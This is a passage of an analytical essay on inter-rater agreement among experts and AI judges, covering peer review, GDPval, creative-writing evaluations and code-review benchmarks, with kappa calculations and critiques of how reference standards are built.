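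## Agreement on research reports and professional work

Experts also disagree about long professional work, even after spending an hour on it. *GDPval* covers 44 occupations, with tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average. A retail executive might forecast revenue, and an industrial engineer might redesign a workspace to shorten walking distances. For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI asked other experts in the same occupation to rank unlabeled deliverables from the professional and from AI models. These graders also saw the request and the reference files, and spent over an hour on each comparison on average.

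Removing the labels did not fully hide who had done the work. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If graders recognized AI work and shared a dislike of it, they would have agreed more often without judging any better.

OpenAI took three outputs from each model for every task and had three experts grade each output. Agreement between two experts who graded the same output averaged 70.8%, excluding 12 tasks that OpenAI's automated grader could not grade reliably. A grade was 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement was one minus the difference between the two experts' grades, so a tie and a preference counted as half an agreement.

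This choice matters when comparing studies. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of verdicts, 55 pairs share a preference, 5 are both ties, 22 combine a tie with a preference, and 18 have opposite preferences. OpenAI's method gives 71% agreement. Counting a tie and a preference as a disagreement, as Hwang and colleagues did, gives 60%. Leaving out every pair that includes a tie, as Stiennon and colleagues did, gives 75%.

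Graders agreed more often about the less capable models. OpenAI attributes this to weaker work being easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win, but lopsided results also raise the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o beat the professional in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 39.0%. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked winners at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time about GPT-4o and 52% of the time about GPT-5.

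OpenAI also had other experts rate GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings called the work bad or catastrophic. A single expert's verdict that the AI lost is therefore an unreliable label, although most of the second experts agreed with it.

### Research reports, by subject

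Lv and colleagues found 71.4% agreement on research reports, almost the same as OpenAI's figure, but the two studies were less similar than their results. Lv's 16 expert judges were well-educated general readers, not specialists in each subject, though they could skip pairs of reports outside their expertise. The researchers encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair.

The researchers also trained the experts to judge consistently. Each expert first judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' own verdicts on at least 80% of them. The researchers mixed more of these pairs in with the real ones, and anyone who fell below 80% had to stop and retrain. They told the experts that when qualities conflicted, answering the question came first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Without the training and instructions, agreement might well have been lower.

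Agreement among the experts varied by subject. Fleiss's kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. These values correspond to raw agreement of about 75% for law and 67% for the arts, a fairly modest difference. Lv and colleagues attribute the variation to some subjects being easier to verify and others more subjective. That is plausible, but the two reports in a pair may also have been closer in quality in some subjects than in others.

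### Whether a criticism is correct and whether it matters

An overall preference combines several judgments, which Kim and colleagues asked for separately. They recruited 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, to assess reviews that the journals' own reviewers and three AI models had written of 82 *Nature*-family papers. The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, which the scientists spent 469 hours rating. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms, 908 in total. Unlike Lv and colleagues, the researchers held no training session.

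The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is its main point correct and clearly stated? They were to answer no if they had even a slight doubt.
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or so minor that the reviewer should have left it out?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

Two scientists agreed on correctness for 85.8% of the criticisms and on evidence for 88.0%. They agreed on significance for only 59.9% of the 743 criticisms that both considered correct.

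Part of that gap comes from offering three levels instead of two. In the published counts, both scientists went on to the evidence question for 583 of the 743 criticisms, so both must have rated these at least marginally significant. If the second question had been only whether the criticism belonged in the review, they would have agreed at least 78% of the time. They disagreed about significance 298 times, and in at least 138 of these cases both thought the criticism worth keeping, but one rated it significant and the other marginally significant.

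The two scientists gave the same answers to both of the first two questions for only about 53% of the 908 criticisms. They both rejected about 36 as incorrect, and they agreed that about 445 were correct and equally significant. If an AI judge or an assisted non-expert had to reproduce one scientist's answers to both questions, the reference standard would be much less reliable than one would expect from the 85.8%.

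This affects the study's main result. A criticism counted as fully positive if it was correct, had the highest level of significance and came with enough evidence. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper met this standard, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientist rated best. But GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often (86.2% against 92.3%). Its lead came mainly from significance, the question on which scientists agreed least. Random disagreement would not favor the AI consistently across 82 papers, but a shared bias could, and the scientists knew which reviews came from AI. The researchers had also told the AI models to raise at most five issues, all major, while the human reviewers had no such limit.

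### Two committees, the same papers

Experts disagree just as much about research by people. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, and they split on the other 43. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, and the other rejected about half of those.

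The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when its chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 23.0% figure slightly understates the disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, close to the 2014 figure of 25.9%.

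The committees agreed on about three-quarters of all papers but on only about half of the acceptances, because most of the decisions they agreed on were rejections. They agreed even less on which papers were best. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other recommended 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they looked up citations seven years later. Rejected papers with higher review scores had received more citations, but scores and citations were unrelated among accepted papers. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. They acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but citations do come from outside the review process.

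The committees disagreed even though each normally had at least three reviewers, who could discuss the paper, and a more senior area chair who recommended a decision. In 2021, 24 papers received opposite decisions from two committees that were each unanimous. Knowing the work well doesn't seem to prevent disagreement either. When the 2021 organizers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

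### Why some benchmarks report over 90% agreement

Some tests of AI on professional work report far more agreement. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. Trained workers and subject experts compared each result with a paid professional's work and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. They agreed 94.4% of the time and took 11 minutes on average.

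One reason is that the question left less room for personal taste. The evaluators judged on behalf of an imagined client, had an accepted piece of work to refer to, and could stop once they found a flaw that made the result unusable. The researchers also revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement reached at least 85%.

A bigger reason is that the agents failed almost every project. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them, and two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% would agree 95% of the time. Two evaluators who each passed 2.8%, but never passed the same result, would agree exactly 94.4% of the time.

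The real evaluators were surely not guessing. About 18% of the AI results had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Two of the researchers rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case where an evaluator had wrongly failed the AI. The 94.4% agreement is good evidence that people can recognize obvious failures, but very little evidence about whether they agree on which work is good.

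Evaluators in the same study also compared pairs of AI results, choosing one or calling them equal, and agreed only 56.9% of the time. They preferred opposite results in just 5.9% of cases. In the remaining 37.2%, one evaluator had a preference and the other called the results equal. Counting those cases as half an agreement, as OpenAI did, would raise the agreement rate to about 75%.

Correcting for chance removes much of the difference between studies. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated from published results. The calculation for pairs of AI results assumes that evaluators used all three answers equally often.

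| Question | Study | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which research report is better? | Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Is this criticism correct? | Kim and colleagues | 85.8% | about 80% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | Kim and colleagues | 59.9% | about 42% | 0.31 |
| Should the conference accept this paper? (2014) | Cortes and Lawrence | about 74% | about 61% | about 0.33 |
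| Should the conference accept this paper? (2021) | Beygelzimer and colleagues | 77.0% | 64.9% | about 0.34 |
| Which AI result is better? | Mazeika and colleagues | 56.9% | 33% | about 0.36 |

Raw agreement ranges from 57% to 86%, but kappa stays between 0.28 and 0.43. Kappas from different studies are only roughly comparable, so the order of the rows means little. The table leaves out the 94.4% agreement figure because its kappa depends too heavily on how often evaluators passed a result. If each evaluator passed 2.8% of results, kappa would be slightly below zero, and at 5% it would be about 0.41.

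The Remote Labor Index leaderboard, run by Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, gives the same agreement figure of 94.4%. Agreement this high may not last as AI work improves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the top score on the index rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. Chance agreement falls to about 73% at a 16% pass rate, and to 52% at 40%. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI results became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time.

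Investment banking gives some indication of how much experts agree when more of the work is usable. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), 21 bankers made 172 evaluations of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, including whether they would build on it or start from scratch. When one banker gave one of the better ratings, another agreed well under half the time. But a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept a result that the first had accepted as one that the first had rejected. For example, if the second banker accepted 10% of the results the first had rejected, they would accept about 37% of those the first had accepted.

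Other high figures come from asking experts to approve a judgment instead of making their own. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three human graders wrote their own grading criteria and scored AI answers to business cases, then reviewed an automated system's criteria and scores. They found all of the criteria and 96% of the grading at least mainly acceptable, and their verdicts matched one another 100% of the time for the criteria and 90% for the grading. Yet the automated scores correlated at only 0.54 with the scores the graders had given independently. Approval is a much easier test than agreement because people can accept a grade as reasonable even if they would have given a different one.

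Two more benchmarks report agreement rates of about 90%, but neither rate measures how often two professionals would reach the same verdict. In *DeliverBench* (2026), an AI evaluator matched an expert on 93.3% of 478 yes-or-no decisions about whether project work met specific criteria. *FinProBench* (2026) reports 89.5% agreement among AI judges applying criteria to financial work.

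## Agreement on the quality of long-form writing

Essays and fiction give judges less to check than freelance projects do, because there is usually no client's brief and often no fact to get wrong. Long before AI could write, researchers knew that educated readers grade essays very differently from one another. Diederich, French and Carlton (*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, 1961) asked 53 distinguished readers to grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to find out how opinions differed, not to produce agreement.

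The 53 readers gave 94% of the papers at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. Part of this spread comes from the number of readers, since a group that large will use more grades than three people would. The correlation between two readers' grades isn't inflated or reduced by the number of readers, and its median was 0.31. If the grades roughly followed a bell curve, two readers with that correlation would prefer the same one of two randomly chosen essays about 60% of the time, well below the 71% that Lv and colleagues found for closely matched research reports.

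More than half of the variation in grades was either random or due to individual readers' preferences. In the rest, Diederich and his co-authors found a substantial core of agreement about the papers' general merit. They also found five "schools of thought", groups of readers with similar standards, which explained most of the systematic differences.

Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with others in their own field. This could be because English teachers judged essays much as everyone else did but with less random variation, or because the other readers had learned from English teachers what a good essay was.

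ETS, the testing organization that published the study, credits it with pioneering ways to get raters to evaluate writing accurately. It also says that teaching writing requires "mutually agreed upon standards". Such standards could make grades more reliable but not necessarily more valid. *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process* (Gardiner, 2004) reports a related objection that raters who give essays a single overall score read hastily and let first impressions decide. Raters with the same first impressions would agree without having read carefully.

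### Trained and general readers of literary prose

Training greatly affects agreement on literary prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a master of fine arts (MFA) in creative writing. The writers and AI models followed identical instructions to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang.

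The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared unlabeled pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI. In one task they chose the better-written passage, and in another the one closer in style to an original passage by the author. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work.

When the models worked from prompts alone, Fleiss's kappa among the trained readers was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality. Among the general readers, it was 0.10 for style and 0.08 for quality. On quality, two trained readers therefore agreed at least 70% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed on research reports, while two general readers agreed about 55% of the time.

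The two groups also preferred different texts. The published odds ratios imply that trained readers chose the AI's passage as better written about 26% of the time and general readers about 57%. The general readers' preference was weak but real. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, the average verdict of 19 general readers would have a reliability of about 0.62, close to the 0.68 for three trained readers. Researchers could therefore get a fairly reliable reference standard from either group, but the two standards would conflict on whether people or the AI wrote better.

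The researchers then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Trained readers now judged the AI's passage better written 58% of the time and general readers 70%, so the gap between them fell from about 31 percentage points to 12. Kappa for quality rose to 0.67 among trained readers but was still only 0.12 among general readers.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a follow-up with the same 28 writers, the same passages and 131 general readers. Based on the majority verdict for each pair, the gap in how often the two groups preferred human writing fell from 38.7 points to 6.7 for quality, and from 19.3 to about 1 for style. The remaining differences were not statistically significant, but there were only 90 fine-tuned pairs, and the 2025 study did find a significant difference using more readers. A small gap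 also shows only that the groups preferred AI writing about equally often, and they may have preferred it on different pairs.

Trained readers may have disliked the prompted passages partly because they sounded like AI. Detection software flagged 97% of those passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers chose a prompted passage less often when the software gave it a higher AI-likelihood score, but the score was only weakly related to general readers' choices. A shared dislike of AI mannerisms could therefore explain some of the trained readers' agreement, but it can't easily explain all of it, because they agreed more about quality once most of the mannerisms were gone. However, that result depends on only 30 AI passages, each used in three pairs.

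Professionals can agree to a similar degree on whole stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators compared stories by a small AI model before and after extra training. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons, which implies pairwise agreement of about 81% if there were no ties. They preferred the stories written after the extra training 70.5% of the time, so kappa would be about 0.53.

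### What each group looks for

Both groups of readers in the follow-up study explained their choices in writing. General readers often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and sentence structure. One general reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences.

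Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division among 101 readers from five earlier studies. For each reader, they trained a simple statistical model that used 17 measurable features, such as sentence length and variety of topics, to predict which stories the reader would prefer. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most. Most lay readers were in a group that gave more weight to readability, vocabulary and sentence complexity. Most experts were in another, which gave more weight to themes, rhythm and changes in emotion. Literature students were spread across both.

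The researchers suggest that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Their evidence is weaker than the grouping makes it look. Each of the five studies had its own readers, stories and rating scale, so differences between the studies could look like differences between lay readers and experts. But *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) also found that literary experts and enthusiasts judged very short Spanish stories differently.

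### How selection and training produce agreement

Researchers often select and train judges until they agree, then use their verdicts as the reference standard. WritingPreferenceBench, a test of whether AI models can recognize good creative writing, is a clear example. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built it from 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, including poems, stories, speeches and advertisements. They encouraged agreement at several stages:

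1. They chose 11 annotators, who had to critique sample texts and justify their views in line with the researchers' scoring guide.
2. The annotators completed eight hours of training. They studied the guide, practiced on 50 "consensus examples" and discussed their disagreements, and the researchers then measured how well they agreed.
3. The annotators independently scored texts from 0 to 3. The guide reserved the top score for original work and gave competent but predictable writing a 2.
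4. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favored the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. They also removed pairs with other large differences, such as in length.

The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed, and the two-out-of-three rule is weaker than it sounds. Annotators who scored at random, using all four scores equally often, would satisfy it on about 63% of pairs, although the required score difference would then remove many of these. Even after the screening for length, the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Good writing may sometimes need more space, or the annotators may have shared a taste for longer texts.

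General-purpose AI judges chose the preferred text only 53.9% of the time on average. Ying and colleagues conclude that these models rely on superficial features instead of recognizing quality. But the annotators had spent eight hours learning a standard, while the models had only brief instructions to consider creativity, style and emotional effect. The models may have chosen differently because they lacked that standard.

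People can learn to apply a standard consistently even if they had no part in writing it. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts used editorial standards that others had written to assess sources, rather than prose. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 for one standard and 0.69 for another.

MFA programs do something similar over a much longer period. They select applicants, teach them and have them criticize one another's work. Agreement among their graduates is hard to interpret, because the training may have taught them to recognize good writing or only to share their teachers' preferences.

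### Skill or shared schooling?

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume argued that the true standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges". These people have good sense and delicate taste, are practiced at judging art, have compared many works, and have put aside their prejudices. On this view, trained readers agree more because they notice things that others miss.

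Hume illustrated delicate taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men try wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap, which shows that both men were right even though they had disagreed.

The trained readers' explanations offer some support for Hume's view. Two readers separately criticized the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, and two singled out the same image in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed, so they were evidently responding to something in the text. The 1961 result also fits his view if the English teachers were more consistent judges of qualities that every reader cared about.

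However, writing programs may also teach people to dislike too much explanation. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who described how American programs moved from the slogan "show, don't tell" in the 1940s to "find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. One question in the guide for WritingPreferenceBench is still whether a story shows events or merely tells readers about them. If the programs had taught a different rule, their graduates might have agreed just as strongly about different passages. The trained readers in the 2025 study all lived in the United States, and many came from the same few programs.

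Researchers readily accept that AI judges may agree because they share preferences. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that two AI judges of literature reviews agreed with each other more than 70% of the time, even on qualities for which they matched experts poorly. It interprets this as a sign of shared preferences rather than reliable judgment. People with similar training could also agree because they share preferences, and no agreement rate among them could rule this out.

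One response is to make expert agreement the standard. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes the psychologists Amabile and Pillemer (2012), who define a product as creative to the extent that experts independently agree it is. This gives researchers something to measure, but it also means that experts who agree can't be wrong. The same paper describes how Doris Lessing wrote as "Jane Somers" in the 1980s to show how much past success matters in publishing. By her account, some supposed experts on her work did not recognize it.

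Researchers also can't settle the question by asking readers to state their standards, because people may agree on qualities that are hard to define. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one AI model could convey a concept to another. Some concepts, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to remain difficult even for much larger models, yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of them. Such agreement could reflect a skill that people can't explain or a convention they have absorbed without noticing.

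Both explanations may be partly right, since schooling could determine which qualities readers value while practice makes them better at noticing those qualities. An experiment could help separate the two by randomly assigning general readers to one of two courses, each as long as the WritingPreferenceBench training. One course would teach readers to value plain prose, and the other elaborate prose. If readers agreed equally well within each group but the two groups preferred different texts, the training would explain the agreement. If readers in one group kept disagreeing with each other, or drifted toward the other group's choices, that would suggest that the texts limit what people can learn to see as good.

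Researchers could also have general readers compare many passages without teaching them any standard. Hume's view predicts that their choices would move toward those of trained readers, while the schooling view gives no reason to expect this. Another test would compare trained readers from literary traditions that developed separately. WritingPreferenceBench doesn't provide this comparison, because its English and Chinese annotators used the same guide and judged different texts.

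Researchers could come closest to Hume's key by planting a flaw in a text, as Krishna and colleagues did when they altered clauses in summaries. For example, an editor could remove the line that prepares readers for a story's ending, and the researchers could see who noticed. If trained readers noticed more often than others, that would show a real skill. But it would not prove that removing the line made the story worse, just as the key does not prove that a taste of leather makes wine worse.

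## Agreement on code review

Flaws in code are easier to prove than flaws in stories, because anyone can run a program and see whether it fails. Code review should therefore show whether experts agree more when there is a fact to check. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, which lists the lines to add and remove. A reviewer reads the changes, comments on any problems and decides whether to merge them into the program.

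Reviewers have to judge whether a suspected defect is real, whether a comment is worth the programmer's time, and whether the change is good enough to merge. Automated tests can help with defects, but they can't show whether a comment is useful. A change can pass every test and still be needlessly complicated.

### What tests can settle

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results, so it can miss errors that other inputs would reveal. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used 90 AI-written patches (small code changes) for Django, a Python web framework. Sixty passed the standard tests but failed a stricter set, and 30 passed both. The researchers later relabeled three of those 30 as wrong because they could not handle some inputs that the official fixes could, and neither set of tests included those inputs.

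Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests required a function with a particular name. A correct solution didn't need that function, so many valid solutions failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some of their tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automated check had flagged, and "not broken" was never their most common answer.

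Running an input that breaks a patch settles whether the patch is defective, but some disputes about defects have no such test. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether 24 reported mismatches between a program and its specification were genuine. All five reached a decision on 18 of the mismatches, and they were unanimous on only six of those. Pairwise agreement on the 18 was 61.1%, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.13. Across ten findings about screens and navigation, the votes split 24 to 24, with two abstentions. Reviewers may differ over how literally to read a specification, even though whether code matches it seems like a factual question.

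### One known defect per pull request

One way to reduce disagreement is to ask only about a bug that somebody has already found and fixed. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, built a benchmark for AI code reviewers this way:

1. They started with SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, each with the patch that fixed it.
2. They used an AI model to discard problems that more careful review could not have prevented.
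3. They searched each project's history for the pull request that had last changed the faulty lines, and kept the problem only if there was exactly one.
4. They gave that earlier pull request to an AI reviewer, which succeeded if at least one of its comments identified the bug.

This left 584 problems, including 174 from a subset that people had already checked. The best AI reviewers found about a third of the bugs in that subset.

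Judges in the benchmark decide whether a comment describes a particular bug rather than whether its criticism is right, which seems to leave less room for interpretation. Three AI judges scored the same comments by one AI reviewer. They credited it with finding between 21.3% and 25.9% of the known bugs, but their estimates of the share of its comments that were useful ranged from 36.6% to 95.5%.

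However, a pull request may contain other bugs. A reviewer who finds one gets credit only for a "valid suggestion", the label also given to a sound comment about style. The benchmark therefore can't show what share of all bugs a reviewer finds, or whether the reviewer would make good decisions about merging. The project history can also be misleading, because the last person to change a buggy line may only have reformatted it.

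The usefulness of a comment still depends on someone's judgment. Two software engineers and a technical director at Nutanix, where the researchers worked, independently labeled 60 comments by one AI reviewer as "bug hit", "valid suggestion" or "noise". Pairs of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. If they used all three labels equally often, kappa would range from about 0.22 to 0.63.

One comment labeled as noise warned that some code would fail on Python versions older than 2.7. The known bug was in a different file and could cause a crash when someone deleted a database index. Whether the warning was useful depends on which Python versions the project supported.

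The paper also used these labels to test an AI judge, and the results can be used to work out how the experts voted. All three agreed on 29 comments and split two to one on the other 31, so average pairwise agreement was about 66%. The two experts who agreed least with each other also gave the same label to exactly 29 comments, so they never sided together against the third. The majority verdict was therefore the same as the third expert's verdict on all 60 comments.

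### A reference standard that failed

Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, decided in advance how well their tool had to match human judgments. The tool checks whether a pull request includes evidence that the change works, at four levels ranging from whether the change meets its stated requirement to whether the individual pieces of code have tests. At each level, "matched" means the work and a check of it are both present. The other main labels are "build-only" for work without a check, "verify-only" for a check without the work, and "not applicable".

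Two raters who had not worked on the tool or the paper labeled 25 pull requests independently, without seeing the tool's answers. With four levels per pull request, each rater gave 100 labels. Dautovi and Wu required a kappa of at least 0.61 between the raters, but it was 0.154, and no higher than 0.184 at any level.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. The paper reports how often, according to each rater, the tool wrongly gave or withheld the label "matched". These counts imply that one rater used the label 29 more times than the other, apparently because the raters had different standards for what counted as enough evidence.

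The tool also failed, because its agreement with the final human labels ranged from 4% to 60%, below the minimum of 80% required at every level. The raters and the tool's builder had produced those labels by settling the raters' disagreements together. The tool agreed with one rater's original labels an average of 24% of the time and with the other's 49%.

Dautovi and Wu concluded that both the tool and the reference standard had failed. When two raters disagree this much, their labels can't show whether a mismatch with the tool means that the tool was wrong, that a rater was wrong, or that the categories were unclear.

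The study's main result was that, across 1,454 matched pairs of pull requests, the tool found "matched" evidence more often in those by AI agents than in those by people. In the sample of 25, one rater's labels favored AI agents by 2 percentage points, while the other's favored people by 10. The tool had almost no bias toward AI agents when measured against the first rater's labels, but a bias of 11 points against the second's and 20 against the final labels. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of their result was due to bias in the tool.

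A more consistent tool would not have solved the problem. At the lowest level, a fixed rule assigned the label based on which files had changed and whether a related test existed. It gave the same answer on every run, but matched one rater on only 32% of pull requests and the other on only 52%.

The low kappa may partly reflect an unfamiliar task, since reviewers don't normally sort evidence into four levels. It is better evidence about these categories than about code review in general.

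### Who agreed in the studies with high kappas?

Some studies of review comments report kappas above 0.8, which seem to contradict these results, but not all of these kappas measure agreement between people. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) compares the answers of an AI model, Llama 3.1, with a consensus that two of the authors reached by assessing 100 comments and discussing their disagreements. Kappa was 0.88 for the type of issue, 0.82 for whether a comment gave instructions, described something or asked for clarification, and 0.85 for relevance. These figures don't show how often the two authors agreed before their discussion.

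*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for 200 comments by automated reviewers. Two authors labeled the comments independently, and a third resolved disagreements. The paper calls its kappas of 0.86 to 1.0 "inter-rater agreement", but they too measure agreement between people and an AI, GPT-5.1.

Both studies report a perfect kappa for civility, which means very little. In the first study's full dataset, 98.77% of comments were civil, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one uncivil comment. In the second, 99.8% were civil, and a sample of 200 would probably contain none.

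The relevance and clarity scores are closer to a judgment of quality, but other AI models agreed with Llama much less than the two authors did. On a larger, filtered set of comments, GPT-5-nano's scores correlated with Llama's at 0.60 for relevance, 0.50 for clarity and 0.34 for conciseness. The filtering may have lowered these correlations, but they still cast some doubt on whether the right scores are obvious.

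*CheckerBench* (2026) used independent labels from three people on 600 items, including warnings from programs that search code for bugs. The overall kappa of 0.852, however, measures agreement between Claude Opus 5 and the majority of the three people. The paper calculates agreement among the people separately.

Agreement between people was lower in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which studied comments on files that give instructions to coding agents. Kappa was 0.63 for whether a comment concerned such a file and averaged about 0.72 for the kind of concern it raised. The first figure covers only the 8.2% of comments that simple rules couldn't classify, so it probably understates agreement on ordinary comments. However, two authors had developed the concern categories while studying about 300 pull requests, which gave them a shared understanding that outside raters would lack.

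| What they judged | Study | Who the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mismatch is genuine | *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* | Five reviewers | κ = 0.13 |
| Evidence that a change works | Dautovi and Wu | Two outside raters | κ = 0.154 |
| Bug hit, valid suggestion or noise | Pereira and colleagues | Three experts at the researchers' company | 48–75% (raw) |
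| Whether a comment is about an instruction file | *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* | Human coders | κ = 0.63 |
| Type of issue | Ben Sghaier and colleagues | Two authors' consensus and an AI | κ = 0.88 |
| Type of issue | Fatima and colleagues | Authors' labels and an AI | κ = 0.86 |
| Bug warnings and other items | *CheckerBench* | Majority of three people and an AI | κ = 0.852 |

People can agree closely about code when the question has precise rules. *OneCodeReviewBench* (Mohebifar and Bit, 2026) includes questions such as how many times a program directly calls a certain function, with rules for which files and calls to count. One author and one of two paid engineers answered each of 100 questions. Their answers matched on 85 and differed on seven, and the engineers abstained on the other eight, sometimes because they didn't know the programming language.

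When both reviewers gave an answer, they agreed 92% of the time. But the examples were short and AI-generated, with a median of 27 lines of code, and the reviewers may have had help from AI. The rules also spared reviewers much of their usual work. Counting calls to a function may help a reviewer find a bug, but it doesn't show whether one exists.

### Approving the same change twice

Whether to merge a patch is the decision that matters most in practice, and project histories record many such decisions. They would be a convenient reference standard if maintainers, the people who run a project, made them consistently. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked maintainers to review 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without telling them about the earlier merges. The maintainers approved about 68% of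 the patches.

The maintainers' 68% acceptance rate is higher than the rate of about 50% at which a second NeurIPS committee accepted papers that the first had accepted, but the two are hard to compare. The maintainers saw finished patches, which may already have improved in response to earlier reviews, and they could have recognized some of them. But they were also reviewing old code without their usual automated checks, and their projects' standards may have changed. The 68% also doesn't show whether maintainers would reject the same patches twice.

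Even consistent decisions could be wrong about whether a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster. Nine either brought no significant improvement or made the program slower on the main task tested.

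## Why experts disagree

An agreement rate shows how often experts disagree, but not why. Disagreement has at least five causes, and researchers could remove only some of them.

### Five causes

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them makes a slip or misses an error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked for an algorithm to solve a number theory problem. One AI response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers but doesn't solve that problem. A rater who didn't know this could easily prefer that response to a better one. Checking the mathematics would remove the disagreement.

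Experts may also have to guess at missing information. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. One psychiatrist pointed out that the raters didn't know how isolated a user was or whom the user might consult, although both affect the risk. Psychiatrists who imagine different users may therefore rate the same response differently. Giving raters more details about the user could prevent this.

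Even with the same information, experts can read a criterion in different ways. In the peer-review study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists disagreed about a reviewer's criticism of a paper that had applied low-frequency scaling relations to a high-frequency measurement. One credited the reviewer for raising the broader concern, while the other apparently judged the narrower factual point. Clearer wording can often prevent such disagreements. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a second rater took one criterion to forbid all embellishment, which its designer had not intended. Adding a phrase such as "at least one section" could have fixed another misreading. However, this rater was not an expert and lacked background that the designer had learned from the community.

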